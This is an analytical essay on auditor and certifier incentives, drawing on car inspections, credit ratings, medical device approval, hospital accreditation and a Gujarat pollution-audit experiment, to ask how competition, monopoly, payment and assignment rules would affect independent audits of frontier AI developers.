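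The main weakness of this evidence is that nobody assigned rivals to stations at random. Bennett and colleagues say their results don't definitively show cause and effect, and they inferred fraud from pass rates instead of retesting cars. Their estimate that the extra passes caused as much pollution as a million additional cars is even less certain. It assumes that each wrongly passed car was about 20 times as dirty as the average, which is true of only the worst 1 percent.

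The measured effect of an extra rival is also small compared with the total amount of cheating. Earlier studies of tailpipe tests in California, Mexico and New York estimated that inspectors fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 percent of the cars that should have failed. The effect may be small partly because owners can easily drive further than 0.2 miles, so even a station with no close neighbour risks losing them.

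Pierce and Snyder point out that an inspector can also repeat a tailpipe test on a borderline car until it passes. A fixed test is useless if the inspector never runs it. In August 2011, New York authorities arrested four inspectors accused of issuing more than 7,000 certificates for cars they hadn't tested (Automotive Fleet, 2011).

### Car inspections in Sweden

Sweden designed its inspection market to avoid some of these temptations. A partly state-owned company had a monopoly on roadworthiness inspections until July 2010, when the government let private firms compete. Stations may not repair cars or sell parts, so inspectors can't win repair work by being lenient. Stations can also set their own prices, which lets them compete on price rather than leniency. By August 2015, the number of stations had grown from about 190 to 422.

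*Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient* (Habte and Holm, 2022) studied 22.5 million Swedish car inspections from 2010 to 2015 and found that stations facing more competition were still more lenient. An earlier version appears in Habte (2018), *Essays on competition and consumer choice*. The researchers estimated that one more competitor raised the pass rate by 0.43 to 0.86 percentage points at a station with a typical number of rivals. About 29 percent of cars failed, so this amounts to one extra pass for every 34 to 67 failures. The effect is proportionally a little larger than in New York, even though the Swedish rules removed the most obvious reason for leniency.

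A roadworthiness inspection gives the inspector more discretion than the New York emissions test. An inspector can measure braking force, for instance, but has to judge whether rust has seriously weakened the frame.

Average pass rates didn't rise steadily with the number of local rivals. Stations with no local rival passed 70.6 percent of cars, those with one to three rivals passed 69.6 percent, and those with ten or more passed 73.2 percent. Habte and Holm therefore compared each station's results over time as rivals opened nearby. They also used local population to isolate changes in competition that didn't depend on the station's own behaviour. These methods account for permanent differences between places. But the main model didn't include the age of the cars. If towns that attracted new stations were also getting newer cars, Habte and Holm may have mistaken the effect of newer cars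 for more lenient inspectors.

Neither study compares private competition with public inspection. Habte cites research by Thomas Hubbard, who found that cars in California failed more often when state officials inspected them than when private firms did. This suggests that whether inspectors are private may matter, as well as how many there are.

### Three agencies rate corporate bonds

Credit rating agencies use judgment, but investors can later check whether the rated companies repaid their debts. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated ratings of American corporate bonds. A third agency, Fitch, expanded from the late 1990s, much faster in some industries than in others. In the median industry, its share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

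Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to study the two older agencies' ratings from 1995 to 2006. The older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger share. A rise of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share went with a one-step upgrade for about one company in five. The estimate fell to one in nine, and was statistically weaker, when Becker and Milbourn compared each company with itself over time and adjusted for its finances. For individual bonds, it was about one in 17.

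The companies might have earned higher ratings by becoming safer, but the ratings also became less informative. They were less closely related to bond yields, which reflect the risk that investors see, and they predicted defaults less well. In one analysis, Becker and Milbourn compared companies that the agency considered speculative with those it considered relatively safe. The speculative ones were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

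Becker and Milbourn think this happened because competition reduced the future profits that Moody's and S&P could expect from a reputation for accuracy. Auditor shopping can't easily explain it, because the two agencies rated almost every publicly issued corporate bond in the United States, whether or not the issuer paid, so a company couldn't suppress a bad rating by turning to Fitch.

The study's weakness is that Fitch didn't expand at random. Becker and Milbourn allowed for permanent differences between industries and for changes that affected all industries in the same year. They also found that Fitch hadn't grown faster where borrowing or profits were rising. But some other change within particular industries might have both attracted Fitch and raised ratings.

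Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) tested this possibility in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* After adjusting for unobserved features of industries, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings, and concluded that competition doesn't inflate ratings. This seriously challenges the first of Becker and Milbourn's results, but it doesn't by itself explain why the ratings predicted defaults less well.

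Research on other markets suggests that the effect of competition depends partly on who the new competitor is. One study, summarised by the Hong Kong university HKUST (2023), examined S&P's ratings in Japan. After American regulators recognised JCR, a Japanese agency, S&P's ratings of Japanese companies rose relative to its ratings of companies elsewhere. The researchers concluded that the big global agencies are stricter when they have more market power.

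The evidence on government debt ratings is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers ratings from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a fourth agency, DBRS, gained share. DBRS seems to have been fairly lenient, so its rivals weren't simply copying it. Pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings for market share.

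Insurers have recently been buying more private loans, and some critics think the smaller agencies rating these loans understate the risk, as Gilmore (2025) reports in *Insurers and private credit*.

### A stricter rival in insurance

In 2002, the chairman of Moody's warned American regulators that new rating agencies tended to attract issuers by offering higher ratings. But Moody's had an obvious interest in keeping rivals out, and S&P had already entered another market by offering lower ratings.

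Insurers also buy ratings, which tell customers how likely the insurer is to be able to pay claims. The agency A.M. Best had this market nearly to itself for decades, until S&P entered in the late 1980s. S&P had fully rated only 25 property and liability insurers by 1992, but more than 250 by the end of the 1990s. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012), in *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market*, used public data to estimate each insurer's chance of becoming insolvent within a year. They found that S&P required higher standards than A.M. Best for a similar grade. The insurers that sought S&P's rating were also better than average for their A.M. Best grade.

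Doherty and colleagues explain why a strict new rating agency can attract clients. Suppose A.M. Best gives an A to ten insurers whose chances of failing within a year range from 0.1 to 1 percent. A customer who sees only the grade will treat them all as about average. The safest insurers therefore lose business, which gives them a reason to pay for a second, stricter A that the others can't get, but not for a lenient one.

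This worked because some customers cared about the difference. Insurance brokers often won't recommend a company with an A.M. Best rating below A-minus, and business customers usually want a highly rated insurer. Insurers also usually got an S&P rating in addition to their A.M. Best rating, not in place of it. In 2000, A.M. Best covered about 95 percent of insurers and S&P about 28 percent.

The evidence comes from a single entrant that was already famous, and insurers chose whether to seek its rating. Doherty and colleagues corrected for that choice statistically, but such corrections depend on assumptions. Their result still shows that a new competitor need not be lenient to win clients. An AI developer with unusually good safeguards might pay for a stricter audit if its customers compared auditors, but a developer that wants an audit only to satisfy the Illinois law has no such reason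 to do so.

Stock analysts may be another exception. Becker and Milbourn cite research by Hong and Kacperczyk, who found that competition among analysts had positive effects. Investors, not the companies being analyzed, indirectly pay for this work. They can also check an analyst's short-term forecast much sooner than a rating on a 20-year bond.

### Medical devices in Europe

The European Union leaves the approval of riskier medical devices to notified bodies, the same type of assessor that its AI Act uses. A manufacturer can choose a qualified notified body in any member country, and the certificate is valid throughout the Union. There were about 80 of these bodies around 2012.

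That year, journalists from the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph tried to get approval for a hip implant that didn't exist. They posed as a manufacturer and sent out a file describing a metal-on-metal hip with dangerous flaws. The design resembled a real implant that its maker had recalled because too many had failed. A Slovak notified body was willing to approve it.

The reviewers had to use judgment about a technical file because there was no implant to test. We can't tell from one undercover investigation how common such decisions were, or whether competition caused this one. A real manufacturer would also have had to let inspectors into its factory, but a manufacturer looking for leniency has to find only one assessor willing to give it.

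The scandal over PIP breast implants had a different cause. PIP, a French company, filled many of its implants with industrial silicone instead of the gel in its approved design. French officials discovered this in 2010, by which time hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received its implants. PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German inspection company. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, according to a 2017 judgment of the European Court of Justice. It never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants.

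PIP's staff deceived TÜV Rheinland too, by hiding the unapproved silicone before visits. A Paris appeals court still ruled in 2021 that the inspectors had been negligent. Auditor shopping doesn't explain their failure, because PIP kept the same notified body for more than a decade. TÜV Rheinland also had many other clients and a valuable reputation, which should have made it less dependent on PIP. These advantages didn't help much while its inspectors mainly checked procedures and told PIP when they were coming. A chemical test of an implant bought from a clinic could have exposed the fraud.

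A 2017 EU regulation, which began to apply in May 2021, addressed several of these weaknesses, though manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer of riskier devices at least once every five years and test samples of its products. A manufacturer must say whether another notified body has refused its application, or whether it withdrew an application before a decision, so the next notified body can see if it has been shopping around. National authorities and EU experts jointly assess the notified bodies, and independent experts review their work on some of the riskiest implants.

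The stricter rules left manufacturers with fewer assessors. In 2023 the EU extended its deadlines for older devices because of long queues, and by 2025 about 50 notified bodies had qualified. A smaller pool gives a bad manufacturer fewer chances to find a lenient assessor, but patients may wait longer for useful devices.

### Security and AI management certificates

Many software companies buy security audits to reassure business customers. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls. Under ISO 27001, an international standard, a certifier checks how a company manages information security. Under ISO 42001, a similar standard for AI published in 2023, a company can get a certificate by showing that it has a suitable system for managing its AI, without reaching any particular refusal rate. All three are closer to process-only audits than to metric-based ones.

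The most prominent recent dispute concerns Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for such audits. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes claims that Delve fabricated evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 and directed customers to audit firms that approved reports with little checking. The accusers, anonymous former customers writing as DeepDelver in *Delve*, allege that Delve drafted the auditors' tests and conclusions in advance. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, they also say that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports they examined were nearly identical.

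Delve disputes the allegations. It says that it gives auditors templates but doesn't write their reports, and that the auditors are independent and accredited, according to Development Corporate. Inc. reports that Delve attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. It also reports that several clients, including the AI coding company Lovable, said they were moving to Delve's rivals.

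The claims are anonymous and disputed, so they are much weaker evidence than the studies of car inspections. Similar wording proves little by itself, since auditors who apply the same criteria will describe many controls in the same way. Identical test results for companies with different systems would be more suspicious. A customer who receives only the finished report may be unable to tell whether the auditor tested anything. IANS notes that companies relying on a flawed certificate may face legal trouble. They therefore have a reason to ask for the evidence behind it, though the auditor may not share it.

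### When a metric protected the standard

These cases differ from frontier AI in ways that affect how much weight each one deserves.

| Case | What the inspector applied | With more competition or choice | Compared with frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York emissions tests | Fixed rule | More passes, but only for older cars | Millions of small clients; a second inspector can easily retest a car |
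| Swedish car inspections | Measurements and judgment | More passes | Millions of small clients; inspectors can't sell repairs |
| Corporate bond ratings | Judgment | Disputed | Few raters and large repeat clients, as in AI; but defaults eventually test the ratings |
| Insurers' ratings | Judgment | The newcomer was stricter | Customers compare grades, which few users of AI do with audits |
| European medical devices | Technical files and procedures | One assessor was willing to approve a fake hip | Closest legal model for Europe's AI Act; but many manufacturers, and products that outsiders can test |
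| SOC 2 and ISO certificates | Mainly procedures and controls | Allegations only | Closest subject matter; but many small clients |

The best evidence that a metric can restrain inspectors is the difference between older and newer cars in New York. A regulator that wants a metric to restrain AI auditors therefore has to care about small details, such as how many times a developer may retake a biology test.

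It also has to watch for judgments hidden in the metric. American patients in intensive care once had priority for liver transplants. Bennett and colleagues describe research by their co-author Jason Snyder, which found that competition led transplant centres to admit patients to intensive care unnecessarily to move them up the list. The priority rule was clear, but the hospital decided who needed intensive care. In 2002, the United States began ranking most patients by laboratory results, which a hospital can't change by moving someone to another ward. The biology test has a similar weak point, because someone has to decide which answers count as refusals.

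We can't tell from these studies how large the effect would be in a market with six clients, where losing one would hurt an auditor far more than it would a New York station. But a metric is much easier to enforce when there are few clients. New York made nearly 7,000 checks on its stations in 2010, or about one for every 1,000 tests. If auditors tested ten frontier models a year, an agency could repeat every test. Repeating a process-only audit would settle less, since honest auditors can disagree.

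## Would a single certifier raise its standards?

A single certifier can be strict without losing clients to rivals, but the lack of rivals also gives it little reason to improve its tests or tell the public much about what it finds. Economic theory supports both effects, and near-monopoly certifiers have been strict in some cases and lax in others. AI auditing might end up with a single certifier even if nobody plans it, since six large developers may not provide enough work for several good auditors.

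### An honest monopolist can reveal very little

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies markets where sellers know the quality of their products and buyers don't. The certifier never lies but decides how much of what it learns to publish. In a class of these markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimum standard.

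Suppose products' values to buyers are spread evenly from $0 to $100, and the certifier sells every applicant the same certificate for $50. If buyers assume that a seller without a certificate has the worst product, every seller applies. Buyers can't distinguish between certified products, so they pay the average value of $50, all of which goes to the certifier. If the certifier instead revealed each product's exact value for a flat fee, its most profitable fee would be $25. Only the better half of sellers would pay, so it would earn an average of $12.50 per seller, a quarter of what it earns by giving everyone the same certificate.

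Sellers of the best products lose most from this. A seller whose product is worth $90 pays $50 for the certificate and then sells for $50. A rival certifier could offer to reveal the true value for $30, which would leave that seller with $60. As these sellers switched, the first certificate would lose value, and sellers of the next-best products would switch too. Lizzeri showed that competition can lead to full disclosure, and S&P's entry into insurance ratings as a stricter rival followed a similar logic. On this theory, a monopoly AI certifier would offer a pass that nearly every developer could get, and would publish no scores.

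In Lizzeri's markets, every sale that ought to happen would happen without certificates, so they only move money between traders. Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out in *Certification and Market Transparency* that hiding everything is most profitable only in such markets. A monopoly certifier earns most by revealing everything if information prevents bad trades, tests cost nothing and the fee can vary with the result.

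Lizzeri also took the quality of the products as given. In *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries*, Albano and Lizzeri (1997) let producers choose it and found that their choice depends heavily on how much the certifier reveals. McClure explains in *Albano and Lizzeri (2001)* that producers make worse products than they would under full disclosure because they don't receive the whole benefit of an improvement. A developer that gets the same pass for refusing 99 percent of dangerous requests as for refusing 99.9 percent has little commercial reason to improve from one to the other.

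Celik and Strausz (2026), in *Informative Certification*, distinguish between what a seller already knows and what only a new test would show. In their model, a monopoly certifier reveals everything sellers know but limits its testing, even though tests cost it nothing. It gets sellers to reveal what they know by offering certificates at different prices, and it keeps the whole gain from this. Accurate tests are less profitable because they are worth most to sellers who expect to do well. Those sellers could pose as weaker ones to get a test at a lower price, so the certifier has to leave them some of the profit.

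In one example, the market achieves half the possible benefit without a certifier and two-thirds with one, even though the certifier runs no informative test. An AI certifier like this would relay what a developer's staff knew about an AI model but do little testing of its own. That is closer to a process-only audit than to a metric-based one. The comparison is loose, because the economic model covers voluntary certificates that help to sell a product.

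### A monopolist has more to lose by lying

Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, studied the opposite problem. This certifier promises to report exact quality, but it may take a bribe to report a false one. Buyers learn the truth once they use the product, and they never trust a certifier again after one lie. As in the earlier reputation calculation, the certifier stays honest only if its future profits are worth more than the bribe:

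*λ*(1 − *p*) ≤ *δ*/(1 − *δ*) × (1 − 2*p*)(*p* − *c*)

Quality runs from 0 to 1, *p* is the certifier's fee and *c* is the cost of a test. The largest bribe a seller would pay is 1 − *p*. The certifier can enjoy a share *λ* of it, which is less than 1 if the bribe comes in an awkward form such as a consulting contract. On the right, 1 − 2*p* is the share of sellers that buy an honest certificate, and *δ* is the value today of a dollar of profit in the next period.

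If tests cost nothing, bribes come in cash and the certifier charges its most profitable fee, 0.25, it stays honest when *δ* is at least 0.86. If it had to share the same clients equally with rivals, *δ* would have to be at least 0.92 with one rival and 0.95 with two. Strausz concludes that honest certification is a natural monopoly, and that price competition would itself leave only one certifier.

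The fee needed to prevent bribery may even be higher than the one that maximises the monopolist's profit. When certificates cost more, some fairly good products go without one, so buyers pay more for uncertified products. A bad seller then gains less from a false certificate and offers a smaller bribe. A regulator that capped fees to protect developers could therefore make the certifier easier to corrupt.

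Lizzeri and Strausz reach different conclusions about monopoly because they consider different failures. Lizzeri's certifier is always truthful but can choose to be vague, while Strausz's must name an exact quality and can lie about it. A real monopolist could be both honest and uninformative. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) connects the two ideas by arguing that nobody has a reason to pay a bribe for a better certificate if certificates reveal nothing. But producers won't work to improve quality if the certificate doesn't reveal it.

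Like any argument from reputation, Strausz's case for monopoly is weaker for rare catastrophes and stronger for metric-based audits that someone else can repeat.

### Who asks for the certificate

Stahl and Strausz mainly ask whether the seller or the buyer should pay a monopoly certifier. If sellers pay, only those with good products buy a certificate, so buyers also learn something from the absence of one. If buyers pay, they use the certifier to check suspicious claims, and they want more checks when they are less sure what they are getting. The certifier most wants buyers to think an expensive product is equally likely to be good or bad, and it sets its fee to keep their beliefs as close to that as it can.

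In this model, payment by the seller is better for the public and more profitable for the certifier. This seems to be only limited support for letting developers pay AI auditors, because Stahl and Strausz assume that the certifier is honest and that certification is voluntary. The Illinois law requires every large developer to have an audit, so no one can learn anything from a developer's decision to get one. Stahl and Strausz also make an exception for subsidised nonprofits that charge buyers less than a test costs. Consumer Reports, which sells its product tests to readers and takes donations, may fit this description.

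### What different certifiers want

These models assume that a certifier wants profit, but a nonprofit or state agency may care more about its reputation or avoiding blame. Any certifier may also want to avoid trouble. The economist John Hicks suggested in 1935 that monopolists value a quiet life more than extra profit.

| Certifier | Reasons to be strict | Reasons to be lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Private monopolist | Future profits; lawsuits after a disaster | Fees from clients that could skip a voluntary audit; the cost of better tests |
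| Nonprofit | Its mission and reputation | Fees that pay its staff; clients on its board |
| State agency | Blame for a visible disaster | Pressure from companies over delays; too few specialists |

A monopoly protects a private certifier from pressure by its clients only if the law requires the audit, since a developer can cancel a voluntary one. Even when audits are compulsory, unhappy developers can ask legislators to license a second certifier.

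A nonprofit has no shareholders, but it still has to pay salaries, and its standards depend heavily on who chooses its board. A state agency is the least likely to need any particular client's fee. Its officials have more reason to fear blame, which can make them too strict or too lenient.

### Uneven blame at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which new drugs companies may sell in the United States, and a company that dislikes its decision has no other agency to try. Journalists can find the victims of a deadly drug that the FDA approved, but when people die because it delayed a drug, their families seldom know that the drug would have saved them. In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, complained that Congress had held countless hearings to criticise approvals but, as far as he could find, none about a failure to approve a drug.

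Suppose an official thinks a new drug has a 90 percent chance of saving 100 lives and a 10 percent chance of causing 200 deaths. Approving it would save 70 lives on average. But if the official expects full blame for deaths the drug causes and only a twentieth as much for deaths from delay, the expected blame is equivalent to 20 deaths for approval and 4.5 for refusal, so refusal is safer for the official's career.

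In the FDA's most famous success, its reviewer Frances Kelsey held up approval of thalidomide in 1960 and 1961. The sedative caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly in other countries. Kelsey was right to want more evidence, and President Kennedy gave her a medal for her caution, but officials are seldom honored for approving a good drug six months early.

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat compared the harm from both kinds of mistake. The usual standard allows a useless drug a 2.5 percent chance of passing a trial. They calculated that the best figure would be 24 to 28 percent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, but only 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. By this estimate, the FDA's standard was much too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lenient for prostate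 cancer, so uneven blame can't be the whole explanation.

Blame for delay has more effect when the people hurt by the delay are organised. In October 1988, AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to drugs. Under a 1992 law, drug companies began to pay fees to fund more reviewers and the FDA committed to deadlines, after which reviews became much faster.

An AI agency might face the opposite imbalance from the one Schmidt described. Developers would know how long the agency had held up a release and could complain about it, while nobody could identify the people it had saved from a catastrophe. Until the first disaster, the agency might get most of its blame for delays, which would push it toward leniency.

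### Underwriters Laboratories

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which dominated American electrical safety testing for decades, owed some of its early strictness to insurers. William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, inspected the wiring at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair for insurance companies, and in 1894 he opened a testing laboratory with their support. Manufacturers came to pay for the tests, but the insurers behind UL had a reason to want accurate verdicts regardless of UL's profit, because they had to cover the losses from fires.

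Federal workplace-safety rules at first favoured UL and Factory Mutual, another laboratory with ties to insurers. After a smaller laboratory sued, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration set up a programme in 1988 to recognise any laboratory that met its criteria. About 20 now qualify.

The newcomers test many products against the same published standards as UL, some of which UL wrote. A standard may limit how much current can leak from an appliance's casing. If a lenient laboratory passes a kettle that exceeds the limit, a rival can prove it by measuring the current. Laboratories can therefore compete more freely on price and speed than on leniency. It is hard to tell whether UL became stricter or laxer, because the products and the standards also changed.

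Clients could fool UL even when it had few rivals. In 1980 the owner of Federal Pacific Electric, whose circuit breakers were in millions of American homes, disclosed that the company had obtained UL listings through deceptive practices. UL's public standard and dominant position did not prevent this, because a laboratory also has to test the same products that customers buy.

### The Joint Commission

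The Joint Commission, a nonprofit that inspects American hospitals, had an even more secure position than UL. Associations of doctors and hospitals founded it in 1951. When Congress created Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, in 1965, it let hospitals accredited by the Commission join automatically. According to *Medicare* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, Congress also barred federal officials from setting higher safety standards than the Commission's. Congress lifted that bar in 1972, but the Commission kept a special legal status. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, could withdraw other accreditors' authority but not the Commission's.

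In 2002 the Commission accredited 82 percent of the hospitals in Medicare. A hospital could instead choose a small rival accreditor or a state inspection, which the government paid for. But the National Health Policy Forum's *Hospital Oversight in Medicare* explains that in many places a hospital needed accreditation to compete, and that it needed the Commission's accreditation to train new doctors.

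*Allegations of conflicts of interest* (2005) quotes a Washington Post report that the Commission accredited about 99 percent of the hospitals it reviewed. Hospitals could correct faults before the Commission's decision took effect, so this rate doesn't prove that it was lax. State inspectors found stronger evidence when they visited 500 accredited hospitals within 60 days of the Commission's inspections. They found serious deficiencies in 157, and the Commission had missed them in 123 of those.

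State inspectors were an imperfect check. GAO notes that they found serious deficiencies in more than 45 percent of their inspections in California but in none of those in Louisiana. Just over half of the deficiencies that the Commission missed concerned buildings, including fire safety, rather than care, but it also missed 80 of the 134 deficiencies in care.

CMS's measure could understate this problem. The agency divided the number of deficient hospitals that an accreditor had missed by the number of all hospitals in the sample, and a result of 20 percent would normally trigger a review. If state inspectors found ten deficient hospitals in a sample of 200 and the accreditor had missed all ten, the result would be only 5 percent.

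The Commission's clients had less reason to leave because they helped to run it. Associations of hospitals, doctors and dentists chose 21 of its 29 board members in 2004. In 2017, executives at health systems it accredited, or at their parent organisations, held 20 of its 32 board seats, according to *WSJ Casts Doubt on Value of TJC Accreditation* (2017). The Commission also had a consulting affiliate, which in 2005 earned most of its nearly $33 million in revenue by helping hospitals win accreditation. The affiliate's chief executive said a firewall separated it from the Commission. The case is therefore a better warning about a monopolist governed by its clients than about an independent one.

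A 2008 law ended the Commission's special status, and a new rival, DNV, entered the same year. In 2014 the Commission still withdrew accreditation from only 1 percent of the hospitals that broke Medicare's rules, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient safety issues rarely spur Joint Commission to withdraw seal of approval*. DNV visits hospitals every year and the Commission normally visits every three years, so DNV did not compete simply by inspecting less. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) compared 946 large hospitals that use the Commission with 97 that use DNV and found a significant difference on one of 24 measures, about as many as chance alone would produce.

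The best-known study of whether accreditation helps patients is *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa, Feyman and colleagues, BMJ, 2018). It compared accredited hospitals with those that had chosen state inspection, using records of 4.2 million patients aged 65 or older at 4,400 hospitals.

| Outcome | Accredited | State inspection |
|---|---|---|
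| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The difference in readmissions was statistically significant by the researchers' own threshold, but the difference in deaths from medical conditions was not. Neither deaths nor readmissions differed significantly between hospitals accredited by the Commission and those accredited by other organizations.

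The Commission replied that 93 percent of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, while 66 percent of its own had more (Becker's Hospital Review, *Joint Commission responds to study*). Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, argued that researchers should study the outcomes that accreditation is supposed to improve. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a review of studies from several countries, was more favourable, finding 15 that reported better clinical outcomes, five that reported no benefit and none that reported overall harm.

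The BMJ study compared private accreditors with state inspectors, so none of this tests monopoly directly. The evidence does show that an accreditor can dominate its market for decades without producing a clear advantage for patients. CMS still worries about accreditors' consulting work, which often happens just before an inspection, according to MLO's *CMS Administrator Dr. Mehmet Oz*. In June, CMS (2026) issued a rule limiting such work.

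### When a monopolist moves the bar

In 2006 the Joint Commission raised the number of violations that could cost a large hospital its accreditation from 15 to 20, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Hospitals’ Watchdog Raises Violation Threshold*. The Commission said it did so because it sent more inspectors to large hospitals. Some hospital officials suspected that it had created too much work for itself by making inspections tougher the year before, which would fit Hicks's remark about a quiet life. Because the threshold was a published number, critics could respond at once. Senator Chuck Grassley called the changes "puzzling", according to KFF Health News' *Hospitals Now Can Have More Patient Care Violations*.

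The Commission could have had almost the same effect by quietly telling its inspectors to overlook one violation in four. A hospital with 20 violations would then have had 15 on its record. Reporters would have had no new rule to write about, and members of Congress might never have noticed.

A monopoly AI certifier that ran process-only audits could relax its standards by gradually accepting more broken commitments as "substantial compliance". It could also tighten them for one developer, for instance by treating a late test as a "material deviation" after the developer had publicly criticised the certifier. Outsiders would find either change harder to detect than in a competitive market, because they would have no other auditor's verdicts to compare with the certifier's. Researchers uncovered leniency among car inspectors, for example, by comparing stations with one another.

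With a published metric, the certifier couldn't lower its standard without either announcing that the required refusal rate had fallen from 99 to 98 percent or publishing a score that showed it had ignored its own rule. The FDA had the discretion to approve the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021, but the approval drew immediate criticism, partly because outsiders could read the trial results, which the agency's advisers had found unconvincing. Three of those advisers resigned.

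A published threshold can also stay at 99 percent while the test behind it gets easier. A certifier with no rivals loses no clients if it keeps asking questions that developers have learned to expect. However, outsiders can expose this by testing a released model on harder questions.

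## Which rules keep auditors strict?

Auditors can be lax with or without competitors, so their strictness depends heavily on who chooses them, who pays them and who checks their work. The best evidence on these rules is a randomised experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that new rules made the auditors much more truthful and led the dirtiest plants to pollute less.

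### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 a court ordered Gujarat's more polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited the plant three times a year, measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sent the readings to the state regulator. Each pollutant had a legal limit, so the audit was mainly metric-based.

The written rules looked strict. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report. A plant over the pollution limit risked a fine or closure. In the year before the experiment, the regulator cut off electricity or water to about one in ten of the plants in the study.

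But the plants chose and paid their auditors. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, although the visits and laboratory tests for a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200.

The readings for soot and dust show that plants were paying auditors for passing results. The limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 73 percent of plants at between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, and only 7 percent over it. When the researchers sent other engineers to measure the same chimneys, 19 percent of plants were in that range and 59 percent were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as legal.

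Neither the metric nor the threat of losing a certificate prevented these false reports. A second measurement could have exposed them, but nobody took one. The regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them.

For the audits of 2009 and 2010, the researchers and the regulator changed the rules for a random half of 473 plants. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. Engineers from technical colleges made unannounced backchecks of 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges weren't allowed to audit plants of this type, so they had no clients to protect. In the second year, the fund paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the half of auditors whose readings were closest to the backchecks, 40,000 to the next quarter and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

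False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Firms that audited plants under both sets of rules at the same time were more truthful under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better firms. Some false reporting continued. For soot and dust, auditors still reported 39 percent of plants as just under the limit, compared with 14 percent in the backchecks.

Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the worst plants discharged less into the water. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. This fits how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. More truthful audits changed behaviour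 where a bad report had serious consequences. The penalties in the Illinois AI law start at no more than $1 million, so honest audits there might change behaviour less.

The experiment can't show which of the new rules had the most effect, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. Some separate evidence supports paying auditors for accuracy. When the bonuses began, reported pollution at the treated plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while reports from the other plants barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think the rules depend on one another. An auditor could pocket a higher fee without doing more work if nobody checked. Backchecks would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. A regulator that copied only the cheapest part couldn't count on the same results. The experiment lasted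 only two years, and the backcheckers might eventually have started to collude with the auditors.

### Taking the choice away from the developer

Assigning auditors to developers and paying auditors centrally can work for both process-only and metric-based audits, because these rules change the auditor's motives whatever the auditor inspects. They may matter more for process-only audits, where an auditor can favour a client without saying anything false. Auditors are most tempted to pass a failing client when they would otherwise lose it for good. If an official assigns the auditor, the developer can't threaten to switch to another one.

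The official could do this with only two qualified firms, as long as neither has a conflict of interest, because what matters most is that the developer doesn't choose its auditor. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an AI auditor would. With three auditors and three-year terms, each developer would be audited by all three within nine years, and each auditor would know that its successor would read its files.

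Paying auditors centrally looks affordable. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI audits, wanted $13 million to employ 14 people for two years. If the six companies that signed the White House accord split the cost of a team that size, each would pay about $1.1 million a year, which is about 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million.

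The present arrangements are weaker. Many organisations that assess AI are small and could easily come to depend on the companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that the 2026 policy framework from Anthropic, an AI developer, calls for licensed evaluators, pooled funding and safeguards against auditor shopping. Fathom backed California's SB 813, so it has an interest in presenting support for independent verification as a trend.

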